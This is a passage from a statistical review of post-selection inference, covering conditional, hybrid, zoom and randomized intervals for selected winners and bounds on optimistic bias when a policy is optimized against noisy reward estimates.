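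$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] \ge \int_0^\delta \frac{3.6}{g}\,m\,dg = \infty,$$

because the integral of $1/g$ diverges at zero.

Intervals can usually be short even when their average length is infinite, so the distribution of lengths matters more in practice. By the same approximation, the probability that the length exceeds a large number $t$ shrinks only like $1/t$, so a length above $10t$ is still about a tenth as likely as a length above $t$. The next table gives interval lengths for a winning candidate whose runner-up had an observed value of 2.0, computed over the datasets in which that candidate wins.

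| Winner's true value | Half of intervals are longer than | One in ten is longer than | One in a hundred is longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 84 | 865 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 25 |

The ordinary interval has length 3.92. A candidate that is truly the best usually gets an interval not much longer than that, while a candidate selected by luck usually gets one too long to be useful. The long interval correctly reflects the uncertainty in the second case, but the analyst cannot shorten it by giving up something else.

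Kivaranovic and Leeb found the same growth for the lasso in 10,000 simulated datasets with 100 observations and 14 variables. They also studied intervals conditional on the selected variables alone, whose truncation region is a union of ranges, one for each combination of signs. These intervals have infinite expected length if and only if that region can be bounded above or below. In simulations with 100 observations, the expected length was infinite for most penalties. The exceptions were very large penalties, which exclude nearly all variables, and, when there were no more variables than observations, very small penalties, which include nearly all of them. An analyst can check the condition for a given dataset with little extra computation, since computing the interval already produces the region's limits.

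### Conditioning on less

Conditioning on both the signs and the full list of selected variables often means conditioning on more than the analyst used. Liu and colleagues distinguish two effects of selection. The data may determine which variables get an interval, and they may also determine what each coefficient means, since that depends on the other variables in the model. If the analyst decides beforehand to report each variable's coefficient in the regression on all $p$ variables, only the first effect remains, and it is enough to condition on variable $j$ being selected.

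The vector $\eta$ for the full-model coefficient of variable $j$ is perpendicular to all the other variables, so moving the data along $\eta$ doesn't change the lasso fit on those $p-1$ variables. Variable $j$ enters when its inner product with the residuals of that fit exceeds $\lambda$ in absolute value, and this inner product changes linearly as the data move along $\eta$. With $z$ fixed, variable $j$ therefore stays out while its coefficient lies in a certain interval and enters when it lies outside. The truncated normal is now missing that interval and has no limit on either side.

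Kivaranovic and Leeb show that the length of such an interval is at most the ordinary length plus the width of the hole. For one variable with standard error 1 and a penalty of 2, the hole runs from −2 to 2, so the interval's length is at most 7.92 wherever the reading falls. For a reading of 2.1, the interval is −34.8 to 3.1 when conditioning on the sign and −0.7 to 3.1 without it. Conditioning on the sign makes the interval much longer because a large negative true value makes a reading of 2.1 unlikely, but makes any reading above 2 almost equally unlikely. When readings below −2 also count as selection, a large negative true value would most likely give one of those, so a reading of 2.1 rules it out.

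This works only if the analyst can name the coefficient in advance, and the regression on all variables can be fitted only when there are no more variables than observations. If the selected model defines the coefficients, Liu and colleagues show that the analyst must condition on at least the whole set of selected variables, and that the resulting intervals are often too wide to use. In their prostate data, which had eight clinical measurements on 97 men, the lasso kept seven variables. Three were highly significant in the ordinary analysis. After conditioning on the model, two had 90% intervals containing zero and the third had a very wide interval.

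They divide the selected variables into those with strong evidence (in the prostate data, an estimate about 2.5 standard errors or more from zero) and the rest. Only the strong variables determine what the coefficients mean, so the analyst conditions only on which variables are strong. The intervals became much shorter, though their targets are slightly different.

### Adding noise to the selection

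Xiaoying Tian and Jonathan Taylor proposed the other repair, in which the analyst makes the selection using a noisy copy of the data and then estimates from the original data, conditional on that selection. Data thinning also uses this kind of noise, but it discards the noisy copy after the selection, whereas Tian and Taylor's method conditions only on the selection itself.

Adding noise to the selection step removes the sharp cut-off. Suppose a variable enters when its reading $x$ plus fresh Gaussian noise of variance 1 exceeds 2. A reading of 2.1 no longer means the variable barely qualified, because the noise might have kept it out or let in a reading of 1.5. Given selection, the density of $x$ is proportional to the usual normal density times the probability that the noise carries $x$ past 2, which rises smoothly with $x$. The next table compares 95% intervals for a variable that enters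 at 2 and has standard error 1.

| Method | Reading of 2.1 | Reading of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval, no correction | 0.1 to 4.1 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Conditional on variable and sign | −34.8 to 3.1 | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| Conditional on variable only | −0.7 to 3.1 | −0.05 to 4.9 |
| Noise of variance 1 added to the selection | −1.2 to 3.7 | 0.3 to 4.8 |

The interval is also never longer than the one from thinning with the same noise, which is 5.5 standard errors long if the noise has the same variance as the reading and 8.8 if it has a quarter of that variance. But the noise makes it less likely that the best candidate is chosen. In the earlier example, where one candidate is two standard errors better than nine others, the chance of choosing it is 67% without noise, 61% with the smaller amount and 48% with the larger.

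Liu and colleagues object that adding noise makes the selected variables change from one draw of noise to the next and differ from those the original data would have given. Computing the intervals also requires sampling from a distribution that has no simple formula. Neufeld and colleagues view the trade-off more favourably, noting that very little noise shortens the intervals drastically. Hybrid intervals, which combine conditional and simultaneous inference, are another way to cap the length.

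### How the conditional methods compare

Neufeld and colleagues also compared four methods in their regression-tree simulation, where an algorithm sorts observations into four regions. The methods were splitting, thinning, a randomized method and full conditional inference, which selects on all the data without adding noise. Each dataset had 200 observations, 20 predictors and noise with a standard deviation of 2.5. The true mean depended on three predictors and changed in steps of 1, 2 or 5, for a weak, medium or strong signal, with 1,000 datasets for each. Splitting and thinning used 50%, 75% or 90% of the information to choose the regions. The randomized method added noise to the tree algorithm, with a variance of 0.25, 1 or 4 times that of the data.

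Full conditional inference found the true regions best because it makes the same choice as an analyst who ignores selection. Its intervals were often extremely wide when the signal was weak, but their median length fell below that of splitting and thinning as the signal grew. Splitting and thinning intervals don't shorten in this way because both methods reserve a fixed share of the information for the choice. Using 50%, 75% or 90% of the information for the choice makes the thinning interval 1.4, 2 or 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary one, however strong the signal is.

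Splitting sometimes left a region with no held-out observations because some regions were small. If the tree finds the true regions, the smallest contains about 16 of the 200 observations. With 20 observations held out, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that none of them falls in that region. The randomized method gave narrower intervals than splitting and thinning, and it also avoided the extremely long intervals of full conditional inference.

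Neufeld and colleagues also analysed real data on gene activity in blood cells, where, unlike in the simulation, the noise is not Gaussian and its variance is unknown. Each method sorted the cells into two clusters and tested 1,000 genes for a difference between the clusters. In 1,999 cells of two known types, the uncorrected test found 800 genes significant at the 1% level. Full conditional inference found 686, two versions of thinning found 714 and 693, and data fission found 644.

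A second dataset contained 1,000 cells of a single type, so there should have been almost nothing to find. Thinning and fission still produced somewhat too many small p-values, while those from full conditional inference looked about right, although its Gaussian assumption was certainly false. But slight changes in how the researchers assembled the dataset made the conditional method perform much worse. The method also worked only with certain clustering algorithms and without the preprocessing that the other methods used, and its results depended on the random numbers used to start the clustering algorithm.

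## Intervals for the single best candidate, and which coverage they should have

Conditional intervals can become too long to be useful when the runner-up is close, and Bonferroni intervals are just as wide when the winner is far ahead as when it won by luck. Statisticians have since developed several intervals for the winner alone that avoid at least one of these problems. Most guarantee only unconditional coverage, and specialists disagree about whether that is enough.

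### A cheaper Bonferroni interval

The Bonferroni interval widens both ends, although the winner's reading is rarely too low. Perry and colleagues mention asymmetric versions that take the direction of the bias into account, and a short argument gives a simple one. Let $k^*$ be the truly best candidate. Its true value is at least as high as the winner's, and its reading is no higher than the winner's, so

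$$\mu_{\hat k} > X_{\hat k} + 1.96 \quad\text{implies}\quad \mu_{k^*} > X_{k^*} + 1.96.$$

The second event concerns a fixed candidate and has probability 2.5%, so the ordinary upper end needs no correction. Only the lower end has to allow for ten candidates. In the example, the interval shrinks from 0.19–5.81 to 0.19–4.96. The argument holds for any true values and any dependence between readings, but only when the analyst reports the highest reading. A new method for the winner is worth its extra complexity only if it improves on this interval.

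### The hybrid interval

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, combine the conditional and simultaneous approaches. They allot a small part $\beta$ of the error allowance $\alpha$ to a wide simultaneous interval, then compute a conditional interval that must stay inside it. The usual choice is $\beta = \alpha/10$.

With ten candidates and $\beta = 0.5\%$, the wide interval has a half-width of 3.48. Let $E$ be the event that this interval contains the winner's true value, which has probability at least $1-\beta$. The analyst repeats the truncated-normal calculation, conditioning on $E$ as well as on the winner and the runner-up's reading. For a proposed true value $\theta$, the winner's reading must now lie above the runner-up's and within 3.48 of $\theta$. If this second interval has conditional level $(1-\alpha)/(1-\beta)$, or 95.5% here, then

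$$P(\mu_{\hat k} \in C) \ge P(\mu_{\hat k} \in C \mid E)\,P(E) \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}\,(1-\beta) = 1-\alpha.$$

The extra condition excludes the very low values of $\theta$ that made the conditional interval so long when the top estimates are close. If the winning estimate is 3.0, the interval cannot include any value below −0.48.

| Runner-up's reading | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval |
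|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.96 to 4.96 | 0.92 to 5.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 to 4.96 | 0.59 to 5.00 |
| 2.0 | −0.93 to 4.93 | −0.30 to 4.98 |
| 2.5 | −4.5 to 4.8 | −0.45 to 4.86 |
| 2.9 | −33.9 to 4.0 | −0.48 to 4.12 |

With a clear leader, the hybrid interval has a half-width of about 2.00 instead of 1.96, because the first stage uses part of the allowed error. In a close race, its lower end falls below Bonferroni's 0.19, because the first stage uses 99.5% intervals, whose lower limit is always below the 95% Bonferroni limit.

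The method assumes Gaussian readings with known variances and covariances, but Andrews and colleagues prove that it works approximately in large samples when the analyst estimates these. They apply it to JOBSTART, a randomized trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than \$6,500 over two years, but when the government copied its programme at 12 other sites, the average effect was −\$1,135. In simulations matched to the trial, ordinary 95% intervals covered the winning site's true effect only about 80% of the time. But on the actual data, the hybrid interval was close to the ordinary one, so the winner's curse alone doesn't explain why the replication failed.

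The methods differ more in their second example. They chose the neighbourhoods with the highest estimated economic mobility in each of 50 American urban areas, and estimated how much higher in the income distribution children who grew up there ended up. The average interval was 1.13 percentile points wide with no correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional method. The corresponding estimates of the gain were 12.25, 10.27 and 8.19 points.

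### Leaving out candidates that could not have won

The first stage of the hybrid method still accounts for every candidate, including those with almost no chance of being selected. Zrnic and Fithian developed two methods that avoid this.

The earlier method, locally simultaneous inference, also divides the error allowance $\alpha$. It uses $\nu$ to rule out candidates and the remaining $\alpha-\nu$ for a simultaneous correction over those left. Let $r$ be the simultaneous half-width at level $1-\nu$, so that with probability at least $1-\nu$ every reading is within $r$ of its true value. When that happens, the winner's true value is within $2r$ of the best true value. The candidates whose true values are this close to the best form a fixed list, because it depends only on the true values. The analyst can't see this list, but every candidate on it has a reading within $4r$ of the winner's.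 Correcting for all candidates with such readings is therefore sufficient, and the total error probability is at most $\nu + (\alpha-\nu) = \alpha$.

The later method, the zoom correction, does not divide the 5% error allowance. It tests each possible set of true values $\theta$ and accepts $\theta$ if every reading is close enough to its proposed true value. The permitted distance is the larger of a common radius $r$ and $\Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is how far the candidate trails the best one under $\theta$. A distant candidate gets so much room that it uses almost none of the 5%, so $r$ can be smaller. The room is limited to half the gap so that a distant candidate cannot win in any dataset the test accepts. The interval for the winner contains every true value that some accepted $\theta$ assigns to it.

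Searching through all possible $\theta$ would be impractical, but Zrnic and Fithian show that one least favourable $\theta$ suffices for each proposed value of the winner. Let $S(x)$ be the probability that a reading is off by more than $x$, and let $\hat\Delta_j$ be the winner's observed lead over candidate $j$. If the dependence between readings is unknown, the lower half-width $r$ is the largest solution of

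$$\alpha = \sum_j S\!\left(\max\Big\{r,\ \frac{\hat\Delta_j - r}{3}\Big\}\right).$$

The 3 appears because the least favourable $\theta$ puts a distant loser's true value as high as its reading allows, which is one third of the way from that reading to the winner's proposed value. The upper half-width solves the same equation with $\hat\Delta_j + r$ in place of $\hat\Delta_j - r$.

The zoom interval is identical to Bonferroni's unless some candidate trails the winner by more than two Bonferroni half-widths. Its upper end can improve beyond that distance, but its lower end improves only if a candidate trails by more than four. With ten candidates, these distances are 5.6 and 11.2 standard errors, so the gap between a winner at 3.0 and a runner-up at 2.0 does not improve the interval by itself. The next table returns to the case of 1,000 candidates with two far ahead, assuming that the two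 leaders are tied and the other 998 all trail them by the same distance. All numbers are in standard errors, and $\nu$ is 0.5%.

| Distance of the other 998 | Bonferroni half-width | Locally simultaneous half-width | Zoom half-width below the reading | Zoom half-width above the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.06 | 4.06 | 4.06 | 2.26 |
| 17 | 4.06 | 4.06 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| 20 | 4.06 | 2.28 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

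Gaps of this size are common when the dataset is large. If a model answers 88% of 50,000 test questions correctly, its accuracy has a standard error of 0.15 percentage points, so a model that trails it by about 2.4 points is more than 16 standard errors behind.

Zrnic and Fithian compared the methods on simulated Gaussian data with 10, 100 or 1,000 candidates at the 90% level. Zoom intervals were never wider than locally simultaneous ones, and were much narrower when the other candidates were only moderately far behind the best one. Conditional intervals were often very wide. The hybrid interval was about as narrow as the zoom interval, except with many candidates, when it was wider. On temperature records, conditional intervals were very wide for the warmest and coldest days of the year but the shortest of any method for the warmest and coldest places on Earth.

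The zoom correction needs only a bound on each candidate's error, whereas the hybrid method needs the full covariance. This makes the zoom correction useful for model leaderboards, where scores depend on each other in ways that are hard to describe. Zrnic and Fithian applied it to Chatbot Arena, a platform where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. It narrowed the possibilities for the model with the truly best win rate to six, compared with nine for Bonferroni. They consider the hybrid method usually the most powerful when the covariances are known. They suggest improving it by using the zoom correction as its first stage, an idea they credit to Andrews.

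### Randomizing the choice of the top candidates

An analyst who wants conditional coverage and a short interval can add randomness to the choice itself. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, do this with a rule called the exponential mechanism. To choose one of $K$ candidates, the analyst picks candidate $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{X_k/s}$, where $s$ sets the amount of randomness. (To choose several, the same rule applies to sets of candidates, with the sum of each set's readings as its score.)

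The analyst sets $s$ by deciding how much quality to give up. Among all choice probabilities $p$, the exponential ones maximise the expected reading plus $s$ times the entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. Picking the highest reading with certainty has zero entropy, so

$$\sum_k p_k X_k + sH(p) \ge \max_k X_k.$$

Since entropy is at most $\ln K$, the expected reading of the chosen candidate is at most $s\ln K$ below the highest reading. Bakshi and colleagues let the analyst set the largest acceptable shortfall as a multiple $q$ of the standard deviation of the readings, which determines $s$. For ten readings with a standard deviation of 1.15, setting $q = 0.5$ gives $s = 0.25$. A candidate at 3.0 then loses to one at 2.0 less than 2% of the time. It loses to one at 2.9 about 40% of the time, but that mistake lowers the reading by only 0.1.

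The randomness also makes the conditional distribution easy to write down. With the other readings held fixed, the chosen reading has its usual normal density multiplied by the probability that the rule picks it. The analyst knows that probability because it comes from the rule's own formula, so there is no selection event to describe. If $s$ is fixed, the logarithm of that probability rises with the reading at a rate between 0 and $1/s$. Selection therefore shifts the reading's distribution upward by at most $1/s$ standard errors, and the interval can extend at most that much further down than the ordinary one. For $s = 0.25$, a chosen candidate at 3.0 and a runner-up at 2.9, the interval runs from −2.1 to 4.4, compared with −33.9 to 4.0 without randomization. (Bakshi and colleagues recompute $s$ from the readings, which changes the numbers slightly.)

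In their first simulation, with Gaussian data, the non-random conditional intervals were 496% longer than theirs. Data splitting gave intervals closer in length but chose much worse candidates. Their intervals were shorter even than those of the zoom correction, which offers a weaker guarantee. The proofs assume Gaussian readings with known covariance, or readings whose distribution approaches this in large samples. The analyst also has to use the rule to choose the candidate, so the method can't help someone who has already deployed the one with the highest reading.

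Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, use randomness when the analyst has only a p-value for each candidate. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the candidate has no effect. When there is no effect, it is uniform between 0 and 1, and so is the square of the larger of two independent uniform numbers. The analyst can therefore split each p-value at random into two numbers that are independent under no effect, then choose a candidate using one and test it using the other. In one version, for independent p-values, the analyst can declare the chosen candidate effective at the 5% level whenever its original p-value is below $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, however many candidates there were. Bonferroni requires a smaller p-value when there are more than 20 candidates.

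When the choice is randomized, an interval with conditional coverage, the stronger guarantee, can also be shorter. Perry and colleagues found that a data fission interval, which has conditional coverage, was narrower on average than the best possible interval centred on the winner's reading. It was narrower both with little noise in the choice and with a lot. In a second simulation, with unequal effects, conditioning on a randomized choice also gave narrower intervals. The result doesn't apply to hybrid and zoom intervals, which need not be centred on the winner's reading.

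### The dispute over coverage

Neufeld and colleagues argue for conditional coverage using a simulation in which 90% Bonferroni intervals covered 98% of the time overall but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. An analyst who picks a worse candidate and reports a misleading interval for it is, in their words, "wrong twice". The newer unconditional methods have the same weakness. Andrews and colleagues show in their *Online Appendix for Inference on Winners* (2023) that the hybrid interval covers too rarely when a site with a low true effect wins by luck. Bakshi and colleagues find the same for the zoom correction.

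Another argument for conditional coverage concerns who hears about the result. Suppose a journal publishes the study only if certain candidates win. The coverage among published results is then

$$\sum_k P(\mu_{\hat k} \in C \mid \hat k = k)\,P(\hat k = k \mid \text{published}).$$

Coverage among published results is an average of the coverage conditional on each candidate winning, and publication can put nearly all the weight on a candidate with poor coverage, such as a surprising winner. If nobody knows the publication rule, the analyst can guarantee 95% coverage among published results only if the interval has 95% coverage conditional on each candidate winning. If the study is published whoever wins, the weights are the candidates' chances of winning, and unconditional coverage is enough. Andrews and colleagues derive both requirements this way in their appendix, as necessary conditions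 for an analyst who guards against the worst case.

A guarantee has little value if the interval is too wide to use. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid interval by default because conditional intervals were six times as wide in the neighbourhood data. An earlier draft, *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021), makes the choice of coverage depend on the question. In an experiment on charitable giving, readers want to know about the particular incentive that won, so conditional coverage is natural. In the neighbourhood example, readers want to judge a policy of targeting the best third of neighbourhoods, so it matters less exactly which ones were selected.

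Goeman and Solari object to the conditional approach. They treat the selection and the tests that follow as a single method, and observe that any conditional method has an unconditional counterpart, defined on the full set of hypotheses, that rejects at least as many of them. Conditional control of the error rate implies unconditional control, so the conditional method already qualifies as an unconditional one, and dropping the conditional requirement may allow more rejections.

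In their toy example, an analyst has two independent p-values and discards any above 0.5. Doubling the ones that remain makes them valid given the selection. If one remains, the analyst rejects its hypothesis when the original p-value is at most 0.025. If both remain, a standard correction for two tests rejects one hypothesis if its original p-value is at most 0.0125, or both if both are at most 0.025. An analyst who skips the selection and applies the same correction to the original p-values rejects one hypothesis if its p-value is at most 0.025, or both if both are at most 0.05. The second analyst rejects everything the first one does and sometimes more. The first analyst leaves the error allowance unused in datasets where both p-values exceed 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time if neither effect is real.

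Goeman and Solari acknowledge that their observation doesn't show how to find a better method, or that a strictly better one always exists. They measure power by the number of rejections across the full set, which suits a geneticist with thousands of candidates but is less relevant to a company that wants to know about the one winner it will deploy. The improved method also lacks the guarantee that Neufeld and colleagues want, which is for the particular candidate selected. The two sides thus disagree mainly about whether the question should depend on which candidate won.

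### Three different targets

Both sides of the dispute want an interval for the value of the chosen candidate. An analyst may instead want the value of the truly best candidate, or the loss from choosing wrongly, called regret, which is the difference between the two. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study all three for companies that test several versions of a product. They start from the identity

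$$(X_{\hat k} - \mu_{\hat k}) - (X_{\hat k} - \mu_{k^*}) = \mu_{k^*} - \mu_{\hat k}.$$

The chosen candidate's observed value overstates its own true value by more than it overstates the best candidate's true value, and the difference is the regret. An estimate that is right on average for the chosen candidate is therefore too low on average for the best one, unless the best candidate is always the one chosen.

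The next table compares the uncorrected estimate with cross-fitting for two candidates. In cross-fitting, the analyst chooses on one half of the data, estimates on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Errors are in units of standard errors, and a positive error means the estimate is too high on average.

| True gap between the candidates | Uncorrected, error for the chosen | Cross-fitting, error for the chosen | Uncorrected, error for the best | Cross-fitting, error for the best | Average regret |
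|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 0 | +0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.44 | −0.07 | +0.20 | −0.31 | 0.24 |
| 2 | +0.21 | −0.16 | +0.05 | −0.32 | 0.16 |
| 4 | +0.01 | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.01 |

When the gap is 1, cross-fitting is much better for the chosen candidate's value, and the uncorrected reading is better for the best candidate's value. Cross-fitting tends to give too low a value because choosing with half the data finds the better candidate less often than choosing with all of it. When the gap is large, the uncorrected reading is better for both.

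Berman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated experiments. They compare two treatments using Cohen's $d$, the difference in average outcome divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. When the treatments are equally good, they recommend cross-fitting to estimate both the chosen treatment's value and the best treatment's value. At $d = 0.2$, they still recommend it for the chosen treatment's value, but for the best treatment's value they prefer a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias by resampling the data and subtracts it. At $d = 0.8$, they recommend leaving both estimates uncorrected.

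Regret depends only on which candidate the analyst picks, so no correction to the estimate can reduce it. Berman and colleagues recommend picking the candidate with the highest average in the full data. In simulations based on JOBSTART, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing the candidate using only half the data raised average regret by nearly 40%.

Zrnic and Fithian prove that the zoom interval covers the truly best candidate's value as well as the winner's, so the two targets don't always need different intervals. The argument for the Bonferroni interval, which is easier to compute, gives the same result. If the best candidate's value is above the upper end, its own estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors too low. If it is below the lower end, the winner's value is too, and the Bonferroni correction already allows for that.

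Following Berman and colleagues' recommendations requires a rough idea of how far apart the treatments are, which is often what the experiment was meant to find out. They also warn that corrections make estimates noisier, so a company with a well-tuned existing product may be unable to show that a real improvement beats it. In their simulations, the hybrid interval was too conservative and resampling methods were sensitive to their settings. They propose a different interval, based on empirical likelihood, that first tests whether the candidates are nearly tied and adjusts accordingly. It reached its nominal coverage in all their simulations. They prove that its coverage approaches the nominal level as the data grow, for any fixed set of true values. The amount of data needed can depend on those values, whereas Andrews and colleagues prove that their own large-sample approximation holds uniformly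 over a wide class of cases.

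## Guarantees over every policy an optimizer could reach

The intervals for a single winner all start from a finite list of candidates. An optimizer that adjusts a policy continuously has no such list, because there is always another policy between any two. The simplest model of this case has a true reward that is linear in $d$ features of a response, such as its length or the number of sources it cites. If the optimizer shifts the policy's average features by a vector $u$, the average true reward changes by $u \cdot w = u_1w_1 + \dots + u_dw_d$. Nobody knows the weights $w$, but human judgements give an estimate $\hat w = w + Z$, where the components of $Z$ are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance 1. (The errors of a learned reward model often don't average to zero, which is a separate problem.)

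Suppose the optimizer can shift the policy by any vector $u$ of length 1. The predicted gain $u\cdot\hat w$ is highest when $u$ points the same way as $\hat w$, so the optimizer picks $\hat u = \hat w/\|\hat w\|$, where $\|\hat w\|$ is the length of $\hat w$. This shift has a predicted gain of $r = \|\hat w\|$ and a true gain of $\eta = \hat u\cdot w$.

### Scheffé's bound for a linear reward

For any direction $u$, the prediction's error is $u\cdot Z$, the component of the noise along $u$, which can't exceed the noise's length $\|Z\|$. Scheffé's constant for $d$ variables is the 95th percentile of that length, so intervals with this half-width cover the true gains of all directions simultaneously with probability 95%.

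| Features | Scheffé half-width | Average predicted gain if every true weight is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 32.8 | 31.6 |

The portfolio fitted to ten worthless trading strategies is the case of ten features whose true weights are all zero. As in that example, the proof doesn't use the selection rule, so it also covers an optimizer that stops early or a developer who picks a direction by hand. If the analyst has to estimate the noise variance, the constant grows to $\sqrt{d\,F}$, according to Berk and colleagues, where $F$ is the 95% point of the F distribution. With a variance estimate based on 20 degrees of freedom, it rises from 4.3 to 4.8 for ten features and from 11.2 to 13.8 for a hundred.

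When the optimizer picks the highest prediction, the upper end of the interval can stay at $r + 1.96$, for the same reason as in a finite comparison. The lower end can use the remaining 2.5% of the error allowance, which puts it 11.4 below $r$ for a hundred features. If $r = 10$, Scheffé's interval runs from −1.2 to 21.2, and this interval runs from −1.4 to 12.0.

### Conditioning on the chosen direction

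Both of these intervals are far too wide when the true weights are large. If $d = 100$ and $w$ has length 100, the estimate points in almost the same direction as $w$, and the winner's prediction is too high by only about 1 on average, but the intervals still allow for an error of 11. Conditional inference adapts to this case because it uses the distribution of $r$ among datasets that lead to the same direction.

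The derivation takes two steps. The density of $\hat w$ at a point $x$ is proportional to $e^{-\|x-w\|^2/2}$. Now write $x = ru$, with $r$ the length and $u$ the direction. The region between lengths $r$ and $r + dr$ has a volume that grows like $r^{d-1}$, so the joint density of length and direction is proportional to

$$r^{d-1}e^{-\|ru-w\|^2/2} = r^{d-1}e^{-r^2/2 + r\,u\cdot w - \|w\|^2/2}.$$

Once the direction is fixed, the last term is a constant and $u\cdot w$ equals $\eta$. The conditional density of the length is therefore proportional to

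$$r^{d-1}e^{-r^2/2 + r\eta}.$$

The conditional density depends on the weights only through $\eta$, so the analyst doesn't have to condition on anything else, whereas earlier they also had to condition on the runner-up's reading. Fithian and colleagues show in general that conditioning on a selection turns one exponential family (a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian) into a closely related one, as it does here. The definition of conditional coverage requires each candidate to win with positive probability, but any single direction has probability zero. Neufeld and colleagues note that the ideas extend to uncountably many candidates with additional care, and here it is enough that the conditional density exists for every direction.

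The 95% interval follows from this density as it did from the truncated normal. There is also a simple unbiased estimate. The density is zero at both ends of its range when $d \ge 2$, so its derivative integrates to zero. The derivative equals the density times $(d-1)/r - r + \eta$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r - \frac{d-1}{r}\right] = \eta.$$

The winner's curse is thus $(d-1)/r$ on average. The next table gives the results for a hundred features.

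| Predicted gain | Scheffé interval | One-sided version | Unbiased estimate | Conditional interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.2 to 21.2 | −1.4 to 12.0 | 0.1 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
| 15 | 3.8 to 26.2 | 3.6 to 17.0 | 8.4 | 6.0 to 10.7 |
| 30 | 18.8 to 41.2 | 18.6 to 32.0 | 26.7 | 24.6 to 28.8 |

Pure noise produces a prediction of 10 on average, so the conditional interval for that prediction is centred near zero. When the prediction is 15, the whole interval lies below it.

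With two or more features, these intervals have finite expected length, unlike the lasso's. Their length is about $3.92\sqrt{1 + (d-1)/r^2}$, which is large only when $r$ is close to zero, and such values are too rare to make the average infinite. With a single feature, the direction is just a plus or minus sign, so the conditional distribution is a normal distribution cut off at zero and the expected length is infinite.

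### What the conditional interval needs

The conditional formula is correct only if the optimizer reached the best direction. If the analyst had instead fixed the direction before seeing any data and its predicted gain was 10, the correct interval would be the ordinary one, from 8.0 to 12.0, but the conditional formula would give −2.8 to 2.8.

A training run that stops early lies between these cases. Suppose the optimizer starts at a direction $a$, takes one step of size $t$ to $a + t\hat w$, and rescales the result to length one. With a hundred features whose true weights are all zero, the predicted gain of the new direction averages 1.9 for $t = 0.02$ and 7.0 for $t = 0.1$, compared with 10.0 at the optimum, and all of this gain is winner's curse. An analyst who knows $a$ and $t$ can repeat the derivation with $a + t\hat w$ in place of $\hat w$ and get a valid interval, but one who knows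 only the final direction can't tell how much to subtract.

According to Berk and colleagues, any method tied to a particular selection algorithm requires, at minimum, that the analyst specify the algorithm in advance for every eventuality, follow it strictly, and not improve on it afterwards. They consider this unrealistic for most data analysis outside well-run clinical trials. A developer who tries several step sizes, looks at some responses and restarts from an earlier version of the policy violates all three conditions.

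As with the lasso, the interval is sensitive to an error in the noise variance. If each estimated weight has variance $\sigma^2$, the amount to subtract is $(d-1)\sigma^2/r$. If the analyst takes the standard error to be 0.9 when it is 1, the estimate is 1.9 too high for a hundred features and $r = 10$, and 6.0 too high for a thousand features and $r = 31.6$. The second error is more than twice the half-width of the interval, which is about 2.8.

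Data splitting has its usual half-width of 2.77 and requires neither the exact optimum nor a known rule, but it finds a worse direction. Suppose $w$ has length 11.2 and $d = 100$, which would typically give a prediction of 15. An optimizer using all the data finds a direction with a true gain of about 8.3, compared with about 6.9 using half the data.

### Policies close to the data

The linear model gives every direction the same amount of noise, but real datasets usually contain much more information about policies that resemble the one that collected the data. For example, suppose doctors in a trial assign one of ten treatments at random, and a new policy picks a single treatment for each patient from the patient's characteristics. On average, only a tenth of the patients received the treatment the new policy would pick. Inverse propensity weighting estimates the new policy's value by weighting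 each recorded outcome by the new policy's probability of choosing that treatment divided by the old policy's. Here the weights are 10 for the patients who match and 0 for the rest, so the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{10}$ times as large as if all patients had followed the new policy.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) accounts for the final evaluation when optimizing the policy. It computes the set of policies that best trade off the predicted improvement against the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the data-collecting policy and makes a small improvement with high confidence. The policy with the highest predicted improvement can be much harder to confirm, and in somewhat contrived cases its z-score falls towards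 zero as the number of patients grows. The optimizer uses the training data and the characteristics of the test patients but not their outcomes, so the final evaluation has the guarantee of data splitting.

Bastani and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Chernozhukov and colleagues, which penalizes policies with noisy estimates and provides valid inference after the analyst chooses one policy from the resulting trade-off curve. Because the policies on that curve vary by a single parameter, the analyst has to allow for far fewer choices than if any policy were possible.

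### A bound from the distance to the starting policy

Distance from a starting policy also limits the winner's curse when the selection rule is unknown. The usual measure in the training of language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting policy gives response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the same for the new policy, the divergence is

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

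where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over responses from the new policy. It is zero if the policies are identical. If the new policy behaves like the old one but gives only responses from a set that the old policy hits with probability $p$, then $D = \ln(1/p)$.

Let $\delta(y)$ be the error of the score on response $y$, meaning the score minus the true reward. Suppose that under the starting policy this error averages zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$, which means that for every number $\lambda$

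$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda\delta}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

A Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies this condition exactly, and any error with thinner tails satisfies it for some $\sigma$. The average error under any other policy is then at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$.

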